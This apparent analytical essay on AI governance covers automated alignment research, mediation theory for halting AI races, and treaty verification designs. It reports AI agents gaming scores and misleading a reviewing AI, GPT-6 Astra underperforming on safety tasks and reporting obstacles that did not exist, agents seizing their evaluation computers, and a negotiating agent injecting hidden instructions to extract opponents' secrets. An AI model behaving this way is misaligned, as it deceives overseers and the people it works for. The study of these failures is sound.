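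Kosoy's position is between Christiano's and Yudkowsky's. Like Christiano, she dislikes the term "pivotal act", because she thinks it carries too many assumptions and tends to turn the debate into unproductive political arguments. She prefers "AI defence system", which leaves open whether the defence is one act or many and who operates it. But she keeps part of Yudkowsky's requirement, that somebody must design an aligned AI capable enough to be used in the defence. Critch's immune system would also fit this description if it needed such an AI. Kosoy's change of terms doesn't make her much less worried about the danger, and she thinks humanity should stop advancing AI capabilities and think hard first.

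### AI in 2026: useful and dangerous at once

By late 2026, AI had become extremely useful in mathematics. According to the announcement of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematical problems, and had helped to solve problems that had long been open. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi notes that the proof came about through Anthropic's model Claude and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Arbital had listed proving the Riemann hypothesis as an achievement that would not be pivotal, and the acute risk period is not over.

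Ngo's harmless theorem-prover may still be possible, but the companies instead built general systems that also write software and break into computers.

The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. A typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute tested versions without the public models' safeguards, and breaking into one company's network takes far less capability than overpowering a state. Still, dangerous capabilities clearly grew faster than the specialists who measure them had expected.

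The test also shows that a convincing demonstration can change official advice. After the results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to take old systems offline and to treat any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. This advice was about better defences and did not restrict AI development.

### Automated alignment researchers

The most direct evidence for Christiano's condition comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents did alignment research on ten failures, including deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model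 for about 30 minutes on one chip, and posted the resulting score for the other agents to see.

The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved. If a model gave good answers 60% of the time before training and 80% afterwards, the method had closed half the gap to a perfect score. Each failure had three to five tests, and the researchers combined their scores with a geometric mean, so a method that made no improvement on one test scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. A separate test, which the agents never saw, checked whether the improvement carried over to new situations.

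The agents reduced all ten failures, and their best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. These people spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

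The comparison gives the agents an advantage, because people submitted one-shot ideas that they could not test and improve, while each winning AI method was the best of roughly 150. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct contest. It does show that AI can test a very large number of promising methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour for an agent compared with $150 for a researcher.

In a smaller study, they had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had raised the Opus model's alignment score to 65%, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is close to what Christiano hoped for, with one generation of AI helping to align the next. But Opus 4.8 was only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, and the score covered only the same ten failures. Nobody tested whether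 the improvement would survive a lot of further training on other tasks.

A monitoring system found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model to try for a luckier score, but some tried to mislead the AI that reviewed their plans. None of the cheating produced a winning method. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent could manipulate the tests.

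They also warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability. Researchers can use a 30-minute experiment to fix a failure that shows up in a short test. But some failures may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days, and researchers would need many long runs to study them. Usefulness for alignment would then double more slowly than danger.

### Research that nobody can score

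In all ten failures, the agents had a test score to improve. Much alignment research has no such score. For example, someone has to judge whether an argument that a future system will be safe is any good. Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that this could lead to disaster even if no AI sabotages the work. AI might produce convincing research with serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then wrongly believe they had aligned the next system, whereas if AI had simply failed to find a solution, they would know they needed to stop.

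Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether AI can judge research that has no score. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety experiments and asked experienced researchers to rate them from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their ratings. The team chose 92 pairs of proposals whose ratings differed by at least two points, using only ratings that researchers felt strongly confident about. The task was to say which proposal in each pair the researchers had preferred.

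The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so even the best model may not have done better than chance. Most of the other models did worse. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with human researchers.

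A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* thought the test was unfair to both the people and Fable 5. By the commenter's estimate, people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 did little reasoning and could not search the web. More time might have helped both. The human answers also don't establish which research would succeed. Researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion.

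That last figure is partial evidence against Christiano's 2022 claim that checking research is much easier than producing it in virtually every field. In this experiment, AI could write the proposals easily, but experts could hardly agree on which were better. The evidence is only partial because a finished result is easier to check than a plan, though people who use AI to speed up alignment research have to choose among plans all the time.

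AI also has trouble choosing methods in other fields. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals, based only on literature up to 2025, with what researchers in four areas published in 2026. The models found the right topics but rarely the specific methods that people used. A proposal can be good without matching what people did, but experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated them below the human papers, with the largest gap on chance of success. The ideas that no human paper shared scored worst.

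### When AI does worse on safety work

Christiano expected AI to speed up alignment and capabilities research together. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's November 2026 finding that the model did worse on work presented as safety research. GPT-6 Astra abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 16% of the graded items when researchers presented the work as capabilities research and about 10% when they presented it as safety research. OpenAI's monitoring systems did not flag most of this behaviour.

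Marcus Williams said there was no evidence of a strategy to undermine safety research. A simpler explanation is that the model treated the tasks as suspicious but avoided refusing openly. Whatever the cause, an AI that behaves this way slows alignment research relative to capabilities research, the opposite of what a pivotal process needs.

It also weakens one of Christiano's arguments from 2022. He thought AI systems would not hide their abilities while waiting for a chance to cause trouble, because training favours systems that produce impressive results. Kosoy replied that an AI trained where data is plentiful could still fail on purpose where data is scarce. GPT-6 Astra underperformed in one kind of work compared with another that was otherwise the same, and people had to run a special experiment to measure the difference. This doesn't prove Kosoy right, since nobody has shown that the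 model did so on purpose.

### Christiano's warning in November 2026

In November 2026, Christiano said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He was speaking in the Hinton Lectures, public talks published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals control what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one person against the US military. He would put the chance at about 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes it is much lower in practice, but considers it exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

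Christiano acknowledges that these numbers are not based on a model or a set of similar past events. They carry some weight because he has spent years arguing against Yudkowsky's more extreme claims. He has also seen government and industry from the inside, as a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency and a board member of the OpenAI Foundation.

His main worry is that training teaches AI to pursue high scores, and that AI increasingly cheats, lies and manipulates people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the AI sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. He cites a case where AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation. He thinks this unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim for full control.

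Christiano still does not support pivotal acts. He wants transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination, which are all parts of a pivotal process. However, he has changed his view of how much time there is. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026), he wants companies to pause progress on the methods behind frontier AI until their security and alignment are good enough to continue.

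A pause would help most if existing models are already useful enough for alignment work and not yet too dangerous, because developers could keep them doing that work for as long as the pause lasted. Chen and colleagues' work suggests this would produce real progress on failures that people can measure. For other failures, human researchers would still have to do much of the judging and would need the extra time.

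Christiano also worries that if a company builds a very powerful AI and holds it back, somebody could steal the system, or the methods for building it could leak. A stolen, unaligned copy would be as capable as the original, and the pause would have given the thief time to catch up. So companies need much better security before they can safely slow down, and they need some assurance that their rivals will slow down too.

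## AI help in negotiating an agreement

A government that orders its AI companies to stop needs some assurance that rival governments will do the same, which an agreement could provide. If the leading states would all prefer a joint halt to a race that might kill everyone, it is puzzling that they don't agree to halt. Political scientists have the same puzzle about war, which happens even though it harms both sides.

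Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, describes two states that dispute $100. Either can start a war, which costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each, and both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. In general, if state A wins with probability *p* and war costs the two sides *c*_A and *c*_B as shares of the prize, both prefer any deal that gives A between *p* − *c*_A and *p* + *c*_B. A race to AGI is also expensive and risky, so there should usually be a deal that both racers prefer to racing. Fearon asks what could stop rational states from finding or keeping such a deal.

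### Secrets, broken promises and prizes that nobody can split

One obstacle is private information. Each state knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and it can gain by lying about them. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. This was true, but German leaders expected Russia to bluster whatever it intended, so they learned little from the warning. Likewise, a state that is ahead in AI may hide its lead so that rivals don't speed up, and a state that is behind may exaggerate its progress to get better terms.

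A harder obstacle is that states can't bind themselves to keep an agreement. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Even if they understand each other perfectly, neither can rely on the other's promise, because there is no sheriff to enforce it. Repeated dealings don't help either, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate later.

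How much this matters depends on what a state gains by cheating and starting first. Suppose winning the AI race is worth 1 and racing costs each state 0.2. If a secret head start gives a 60% chance of winning, cheating is worth 0.4 after subtracting the 0.2, and a deal that gives each side 0.5 will hold. If the head start gives an 80% chance, cheating is worth 0.6. No deal can give both sides that much of a prize worth 1, so at least one will cheat.

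The same problem arises when power is shifting. In Fearon's model, a declining state may attack because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. A state falling behind in AI can't count on the leading state's promise to share the benefits, since nobody could make a state with superintelligence keep it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post that applies Fearon's theory to AI, argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

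Finally, the prize may be indivisible, as when two princes want the same throne. Fearon finds this explanation less convincing, because states can usually make side payments, link the dispute to other issues or draw lots. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is a commitment problem. This seems right for AGI. Although only one project can be first, states could own it jointly or share what it produces. But whoever controls the AGI could later stop sharing.

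States may also disagree about how dangerous AGI is. Fearon would not count this as a strictly rational obstacle, because fully rational states with the same information should reach the same conclusion. But real analysts can't work through every complication. Yudkowsky and Christiano, for example, have read much of the same evidence and still give very different odds of disaster. Modestly superhuman AI might help a good deal by checking each side's reasoning and finding an experiment that would settle the disagreement, without either state having to reveal a secret.

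### When a mediator can turn a race into a halt

A small example shows what better information can and can't do. Its structure comes from *The Honest Broker* (Kydd, 2005), but the numbers are invented.

Two states each choose whether to halt or race. Each gets 1 if both halt and 0 if both race. A state that halts while the other races gets −2. Racing alone would be worth 2 if nothing went wrong, but each state thinks there is a 25% chance that its own rushed AGI causes a catastrophe worth −4. Racing alone is therefore worth 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 4 = 0.5, so both states would rather halt together.

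However, each state thinks the other is only 50% likely to halt. Halting then has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, while racing has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so both states race and each ends up with 0.

Now suppose a mediator investigates both states and publicly announces that each is willing to halt. If such reports are right 90% of the time, each state is now 90% confident that the other will halt, and halting becomes the better choice. The announcement has to be public because a willing state that still doubts its rival will race. The mediator also has to be fairly accurate, because halting is the better choice only if a state is more than 80% confident that the other will halt.

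| Situation | Racing alone is worth | Confidence that the other halts | Value of halting | Value of racing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken distrust | 0.5 | 50% | −0.5 | 0.25 | Race |
| After the mediator's report | 0.5 | 90% | 0.7 | 0.45 | Halt |
| A state that sees no danger in racing | 2 | 90% | 0.7 | 1.8 | Race |
| The same state, certain that the other will halt | 2 | 100% | 1 | 2 | Race |

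The mediator can't help with a state that sees no danger in AGI. That state will race even if it is sure the other will halt, and an honest mediator would have to warn the other side. Evidence about the danger could change that state's mind. With these payoffs, a state prefers a joint halt once it thinks racing alone carries more than a one in six chance of catastrophe.

Inspection could also change the state's choice, and good inspection would leave less for a mediator to do. If inspectors catch three out of four cheats early enough to cancel any gain or loss, racing alone is worth 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 even to a state that sees no danger. The expected loss from halting while the other state cheats also falls, from 2 to 0.5. A state that sees no danger will then halt if it is more than 50% confident that the other will too. For a state that sees a 25% chance of catastrophe, the confidence it needs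 falls from 80% to about 36%.

Neither mediation nor inspection is enough if a state prefers an open race to a halt. Suppose a halt is worth 1 to each state, but state A expects to win a race and values it at 1.5, while state B values it at −1. A will refuse even a perfectly verified halt. B could pay A 0.75 to accept, which would leave A with 1.75 and B with 0.25, but A would have to trust B to keep paying. If both states expect to win and value the race at 1.5, no payment can satisfy both, because they value the race at 3 in total and a halt at only 2. At least one of them is probably too optimistic, so a forecast that both trust might make a deal possible.

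### Why a state would believe the mediator

In 1982 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, tried to prevent a war over the Falkland Islands. His envoy told Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight. Galtieri replied, "The British won't fight." *Which Side Are You On* (Kydd, 2003) explains that Haig sympathised with Britain, so he would have had a reason to give this warning even if it were false. A neutral mediator who only wants peace also has a reason to exaggerate each side's resolve, because doing so may bring concessions from both. Kydd concludes that states believe such a warning only from a mediator who is on their side. His example is Russia's envoy, who told Serbia in 1999 to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously.

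For a halt, the more important question is whether the other side will cheat, and the answer is different in Kydd's 2005 model. In a single encounter, a mediator is credible only if it prefers no cooperation to one side exploiting the other. This rules out some people who might seem natural for the job, such as someone terrified of AGI who thinks one state halting is better than neither, even if the other cheats. That person has a motive to vouch for a cheat, so a careful government should discount their advice.

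An AI whose developers rewarded it for the number of deals it reached would have the same defect. They could instead reward accurate predictions and penalise deals that one side later exploits. But both governments would then need evidence that the training had worked, which is hard to get when models learn to game their grading. If the mediator were built in one of the two countries, the other would also suspect it of bias. Kydd (2006) found that a mediator's desire to keep a reputation for honesty can offset limited bias, but a new AI system has no such reputation, and the first agreement to halt AI may be the most important one it ever handles.

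One advantage a program has over a human mediator is that it can commit itself to walking away. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani showed in *Mediation and Peace* (2015) that a mediator who cannot enforce a settlement can be as effective as an arbitrator whose rulings bind both sides. Each side confidentially tells the mediator whether it is strong or weak. The mediator then recommends a division without revealing to a strong side that its opponent is weak. To discourage weak sides from claiming to be strong, the mediator sometimes refuses to continue after a claim of strength, even though this means war. Kydd had argued in 2003 that a real mediator who wants peace would not do this, but a computer would.

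In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) tested the idea with pairs of people who had to share a resource that shrank if they fought. A computer made recommendations using the theoretically best rule, which the players knew. They were more willing to admit weakness to the computer than to each other, but peace was no more frequent. The best outcome depended on nearly everyone telling the truth, and even a little lying made it sensible to reject some of the recommendations. The computer needed no intelligence to follow its rule, so this problem would probably remain if a far more capable AI replaced it.

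### From citizens' groups to treaty drafts

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., *Science*, 2024) tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine with 5,734 participants. People in small groups wrote their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings as in an election and showed the group the winners. Members then voted on the statements and criticised the leading one, and the system revised it. Each question took about 15 minutes.

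Participants preferred the AI's statements to human mediators' statements, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Their groups also became less divided, which did not happen when people only read one another's opinions. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* reports that the initial statements weighted majority and minority views roughly in proportion, while the revised ones gave minorities extra weight. The effects on opinion also appeared in a representative sample of the UK population.

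This is good evidence that AI can write a text that people with different views will accept. But the participants had no secrets to protect and little to gain by misreporting their opinions, and nobody had to carry out the statement afterwards. A state's delegation would have a strong incentive to exaggerate its objections. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the wording of an agreement than about Fearon's obstacles. A critic in Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* also wanted AI to support the human relationships in deliberation. Those relationships matter in diplomacy because the same officials may have to deal with one another for years.

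Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate privately and may break any promise, includes some of this missing conflict. In 2022 Meta's Cicero combined a language model with strategic planning and reached human-level play, scoring more than twice the human average across 40 online games. Later work has turned the game into a general test. For example, *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) lets any language model play and instructs it to record its agreements and whether it intends to keep them.

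*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compared the tactics of language models and people, using 1,000 rounds of negotiation from human games. All the models were worse than people at reassurance, which the distrustful states in the example above need. Some of the models were small even by 2025 standards, so newer ones may do better. But even for a strong player, Diplomacy differs from real talks. It has a fixed board and a known way to win, while governments can change the rules and disagree among themselves about what would count as success.

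There has been little research on anything closer to real diplomacy. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) screened 79,954 records, mostly titles and abstracts, and found only 12 papers that evaluated AI on statecraft. Seven used substitutes such as the game Diplomacy. The other five dealt with military decisions, wargames, escalation, territorial disputes and ethical choices in international events. No public experiment resembles the US–China talks of 2026, though governments may have run secret tests.

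Pozniak and Sania recommend testing AI on small parts of a diplomat's job and leaving decisions to people. Their examples include mapping each party's interests, suggesting policy options, and flagging ambiguous clauses in a draft. These tasks need only modestly superhuman AI, and flagging ambiguous clauses could reduce loopholes. Before signing, each government could have its AI look for ways to build a forbidden system without technically violating the treaty, and the negotiators could then revise the text to rule them out. For instance, a clause that limits "training" might not cover a developer who makes an existing model more capable by running many copies of it together.

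AI would save less time than these examples suggest. The Habermas Machine wrote in seconds what took human mediators several minutes, but writing is a small part of reaching an agreement. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* describes how reforming the US rules for allocating donated kidneys took 20 years of consultation. A treaty might take less time in an emergency, but ministries and legislatures would still have to accept it.

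### Persuasion may be the more dangerous skill

A mediator can help only states that are already willing to halt under some conditions. Unwilling states have to be persuaded first, and AI has become very good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) drew on 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people and found that leading models changed political attitudes more than expert human persuaders did, including professional canvassers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI also change political behaviour.

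In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed a political question with an AI model that tried to persuade them. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a fixed message written by AI, and one with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the persuasive effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained.

These results may not carry over to treaty negotiations, because the people in the study were answering survey questions in short typed chats. A minister has advisers, colleagues with other interests and a rival state to fear, and a treaty has to last much longer than a month. The results still give some reason to doubt that AI will become useful for coordination before it becomes dangerously persuasive. By 2026, AI was better than experts at one kind of persuasion but still had trouble judging alignment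 research.

Defenders of pivotal acts have a good reply to the claim that a process needs less dangerous AI. An AI that designs machines to destroy chips needs to know physics, chemistry and engineering. In principle, its developers could keep most information about people out of its training, so that it would be bad at deceiving them. But an AI that persuades governments needs detailed models of human minds, including what particular officials want and which arguments will work on them, and this knowledge would also help it deceive its overseers. Even the Habermas Machine owed most of its success to the part that predicted how each participant would rank the statements and then combined those rankings.

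The objection holds for a process that relies on AI to persuade the unwilling. But the engineering AI is not safe either, since it could design weapons, and planning to destroy every chip would require anticipating how people would resist. In practice, companies also train their models on huge amounts of human writing, so the models learn a lot about people regardless of their intended use. Negotiators can at least leave the persuading to human diplomats and use AI to produce evidence and check drafts, although this gives up some of the help AI could offer with reluctant states.

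Whether an AI's persuasion is legitimate depends partly on its honesty. An AI that openly presents evidence of danger, which officials can check with their own experts, is acting as a good scientific adviser would, but one that picks a different half-truth for each minister is manipulating them, even if its conclusion is correct. A useful test is whether the argument would still work if its target knew how and why the AI had chosen it. Critch counted violating the norms of public communication among the "forcible" methods he opposed, so by his standard, a treaty won through mass manipulation would look much more like a pivotal act than a pivotal process.

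Disclosure alone is not enough to pass this test. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* describes an experiment in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and the models could still spread inaccuracies unevenly when told to be truthful (Nature Asia, 2025). Related work covered in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* found that the most persuasive chatbots gave the most information and the most misinformation. A government that ratified a treaty because of false claims would have a good excuse to leave once it discovered them. Opponents of a halt can use the same tools, and a company that expects to lose billions from a treaty may be able to afford more persuasion than the diplomats who want it.

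### AI negotiators on both sides

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest large experiment to both governments using AI to negotiate. In a competition, 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for agents based on GPT-4o-mini. The agents then held about 120,000 negotiations over buying a chair, renting a home and taking a job. Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals, though they got less for themselves in the deals they made. More dominant agents got more for themselves but created less value for the two sides together.

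The agent with the best overall score prepared carefully before it started talking and kept its plans from its opponents. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and ranked near the top both for the value it created and for how satisfied its opponents were. These results are encouraging for talks in which each side can give up something it cares about less. However, the experiment treated agreed deals as final, so its negotiations over chairs and rents didn't pose Fearon's commitment problem.

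One agent in the competition hid instructions in its messages that made opposing agents reveal their private bargaining positions. It claimed more value than any other agent, but its opponents' satisfaction was in the bottom 4%. A government that feared this kind of attack would not tell its own agent how much it was prepared to concede, and the agent would then be less able to find a good deal. A shared mediator that held both sides' secrets would be an even more attractive target.

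Agents don't always make good use of what they know, either. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) gave some agents a ranked list of the other side's priorities and found a gap between modelling those priorities and using them to bargain. It then tested whether explicitly telling agents to trade one concession for another would narrow the gap. The main experiments used a 2025 model, so the gap may be smaller in the best current systems.

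*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) looked at whether promises can help when nobody enforces them. In one version, agents representing two nations exchanged a single short message before each round and were free to break their word. Cheap talk made the agents' interactions more stable. This need not contradict Fearon's point about cheap talk, because the agents expected to meet again, and Fearon accepts that reputation can make talk credible when similar dealings recur often enough. Reputation may do less to make promises credible in a race to superintelligence, since the winning state might never need its reputation again.

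Better negotiators also don't remove the incentive to bluff. A government can tell its AI to hide a secret project just as it can tell an ambassador, and the AI may do it more convincingly. *TradeWar* (2026), a test of AI agents in simplified trade talks, warns that methods for better bargaining and persuasion could be misused in diplomacy. If both governments rent their negotiators from the same few companies, both agents may also make the same mistake. Each might accept the same loophole in the draft, and each government would take the other's agreement as a sign that the clause was sound.

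## Two designs for a verified halt: capped training and chips that cannot train

Governments that agree to halt AI development need a way to check that nobody is cheating, and two groups have worked out in some detail how to do it. In November 2025, researchers at MIRI published a draft treaty that caps the computation anyone may use to train a model. In October 2026, a group of academics proposed a "hardwired pause", in which factories stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. Both plans rely on inspectors, sales records, satellites and police. Neither needs a superhuman AI, so both are on the lowest step of the capability scale. The main technical doubts about them concern time and leaks.

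### How MIRI came to draft a treaty

In 2017 MIRI hoped that a minimal aligned AGI would help end the acute risk period. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes from the same institute and keeps much of the reasoning behind pivotal acts. Scher and colleagues still think somebody has to stop every dangerous project on Earth. They estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by the US and China without global enforcement might last a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

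The big change is that states, which already have customs officers, spies and armies, would enforce the halt. Scher and colleagues reject a plan in which governments pause briefly while early AGIs solve alignment. They call it an "irresponsible gamble", for much the same reasons that Yudkowsky rejects weak pivotal acts, and so leave the job to states.

Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time* called on governments to be ready to bomb one another if nothing else would prevent superintelligence, and the draft still allows for force. A coalition would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions against a country that kept working towards superintelligence, and could escalate to disrupting the work by other means. This at least directly answers the question Yudkowsky had asked Critch about countries that refuse monitoring.

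### What the draft forbids

The United States and China lead the coalition and are the first members of its Executive Council. The council acts only by consensus, and each member can veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the system day to day. Other countries have a reason to join because only coalition members may buy AI chips. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could take part without signing, as it already does with nuclear inspections.

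The central rule caps training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, and operations are easier to count.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | US and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run on site, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
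| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³ of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

The ban starts slightly below the frontier of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by the middle of that year. People could keep using these models. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and because training with 10²⁴ operations will produce a more capable model in a few years than it does now.

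That caution now looks sensible. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, two of which set the ban at 10²⁷ operations. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A ban at 10²⁷ would have allowed all of those models.

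### Counting chips and watching them

Because a government can see chips but not operations, the draft also regulates chips. Anybody with a cluster of more than 16 H100s, which are Nvidia chips for data centres, or the equivalent computing power would have to keep it in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. A cluster of that size would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴.

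Each country would have 120 days after the treaty took effect to find its clusters, move them into declared facilities if necessary, and submit a register with serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. If they could not track a factory's output, the factory would have to stop making AI chips. Members could also demand "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites, an idea borrowed from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

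Inspectors then have to find out what the declared chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart's 2025 survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, lists up to a hundred measures. Cameras can show whether anyone has rewired the machines, and meters can record power use and network traffic. An operator can declare what a group of chips computed, and inspectors can rerun some of the work to check the declaration. Inspectors can also replace the cables between chips with slower ones. With the methods of 2025, training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so a cluster with slow cables can still run models but is bad at training them.

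Some of the best verification tools, such as chips that can report their own use and withstand tampering by a capable state, don't exist yet. Scher and colleagues expect such chips to take another two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site, and if they could not tell what a facility was doing, its owner would have to switch the chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten think this last resort makes declared facilities the manageable part of the problem, since an inspector who knows where the chips are can always have the power cut. They analyse only technical feasibility, though, and a government might well refuse to switch off a data centre that its army uses.

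### Banning research

If the treaty limited only compute, developers could still make AI more capable by finding better methods. The draft therefore restricts research on general training methods, more efficient AI chips, and ways of spreading a training run over many small sites. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or self-driving cars, stays legal. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They cite the precedent of the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, no matter who produced it.

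Inspectors can't confine ideas to declared facilities, but only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and notice if a group of them disappeared from public work. If a laboratory developed a better method in secret and tried to use it in a large legal data centre, inspectors would read the training code and refuse to approve it because the method wasn't on the approved list.

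This doesn't work if the whole project is secret. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that monitoring declared chips can't prevent researchers from improving methods in a hidden data centre and training a model there too. Existing models make secret research easier, because an AI that can do restricted research needs relatively few chips to run. To be confident, inspectors would have to check what people ask such models to do on nearly every cluster.

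In August 2025, Scher and colleagues foresaw this problem but did not think existing models were obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. In September 2026, the essay *AI breakout time* argued that GPT-6 would drastically accelerate AI research. A treaty signed now would have to monitor the use of existing models from the start, which Scher and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

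### A pause built into the hardware

The hardwired pause would make the treaty depend less on monitoring how people use their chips. More than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed it in a working paper in early October 2026. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday summarise the plan in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, the Spanish version of an op-ed that Mint ran in English. Fithian, a statistician, and Holliday, a philosopher, give more detail in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus.

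The plan relies on the difference between training a model and using it, or inference. During inference, a chip passes data through the model in one direction to produce an answer, and the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, stay the same. During training, the chip also has to work backwards from each error to calculate how to change the weights, then store the new ones. A designer can build a chip that is fast at inference but practically useless for training.

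The most restrictive version has the weights of one approved model built into the circuits. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) reports that one such chip already in existence, the Taalas HC1, has ten times the performance of a GPU. These chips are not very attractive to buyers today because a chip that can run only one model becomes outdated when a better model appears. A pause on new frontier models would remove that drawback, so data centre owners would have a commercial reason to accept them.

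Inference chips that can load different models would make cheating easier than chips with fixed weights. In much of today's training, a model attempts many tasks and then learns from the graded results. Producing the attempts is inference, so a cheat could do it on legal inference chips and use a small hidden stock of older chips only to update the weights. Chips with fixed weights would prevent this because they can't run the updated model, which has to make the next attempts. Holliday suggests that the more flexible chips could also be restricted to approved models, which would help as long as nobody bypassed the restriction.

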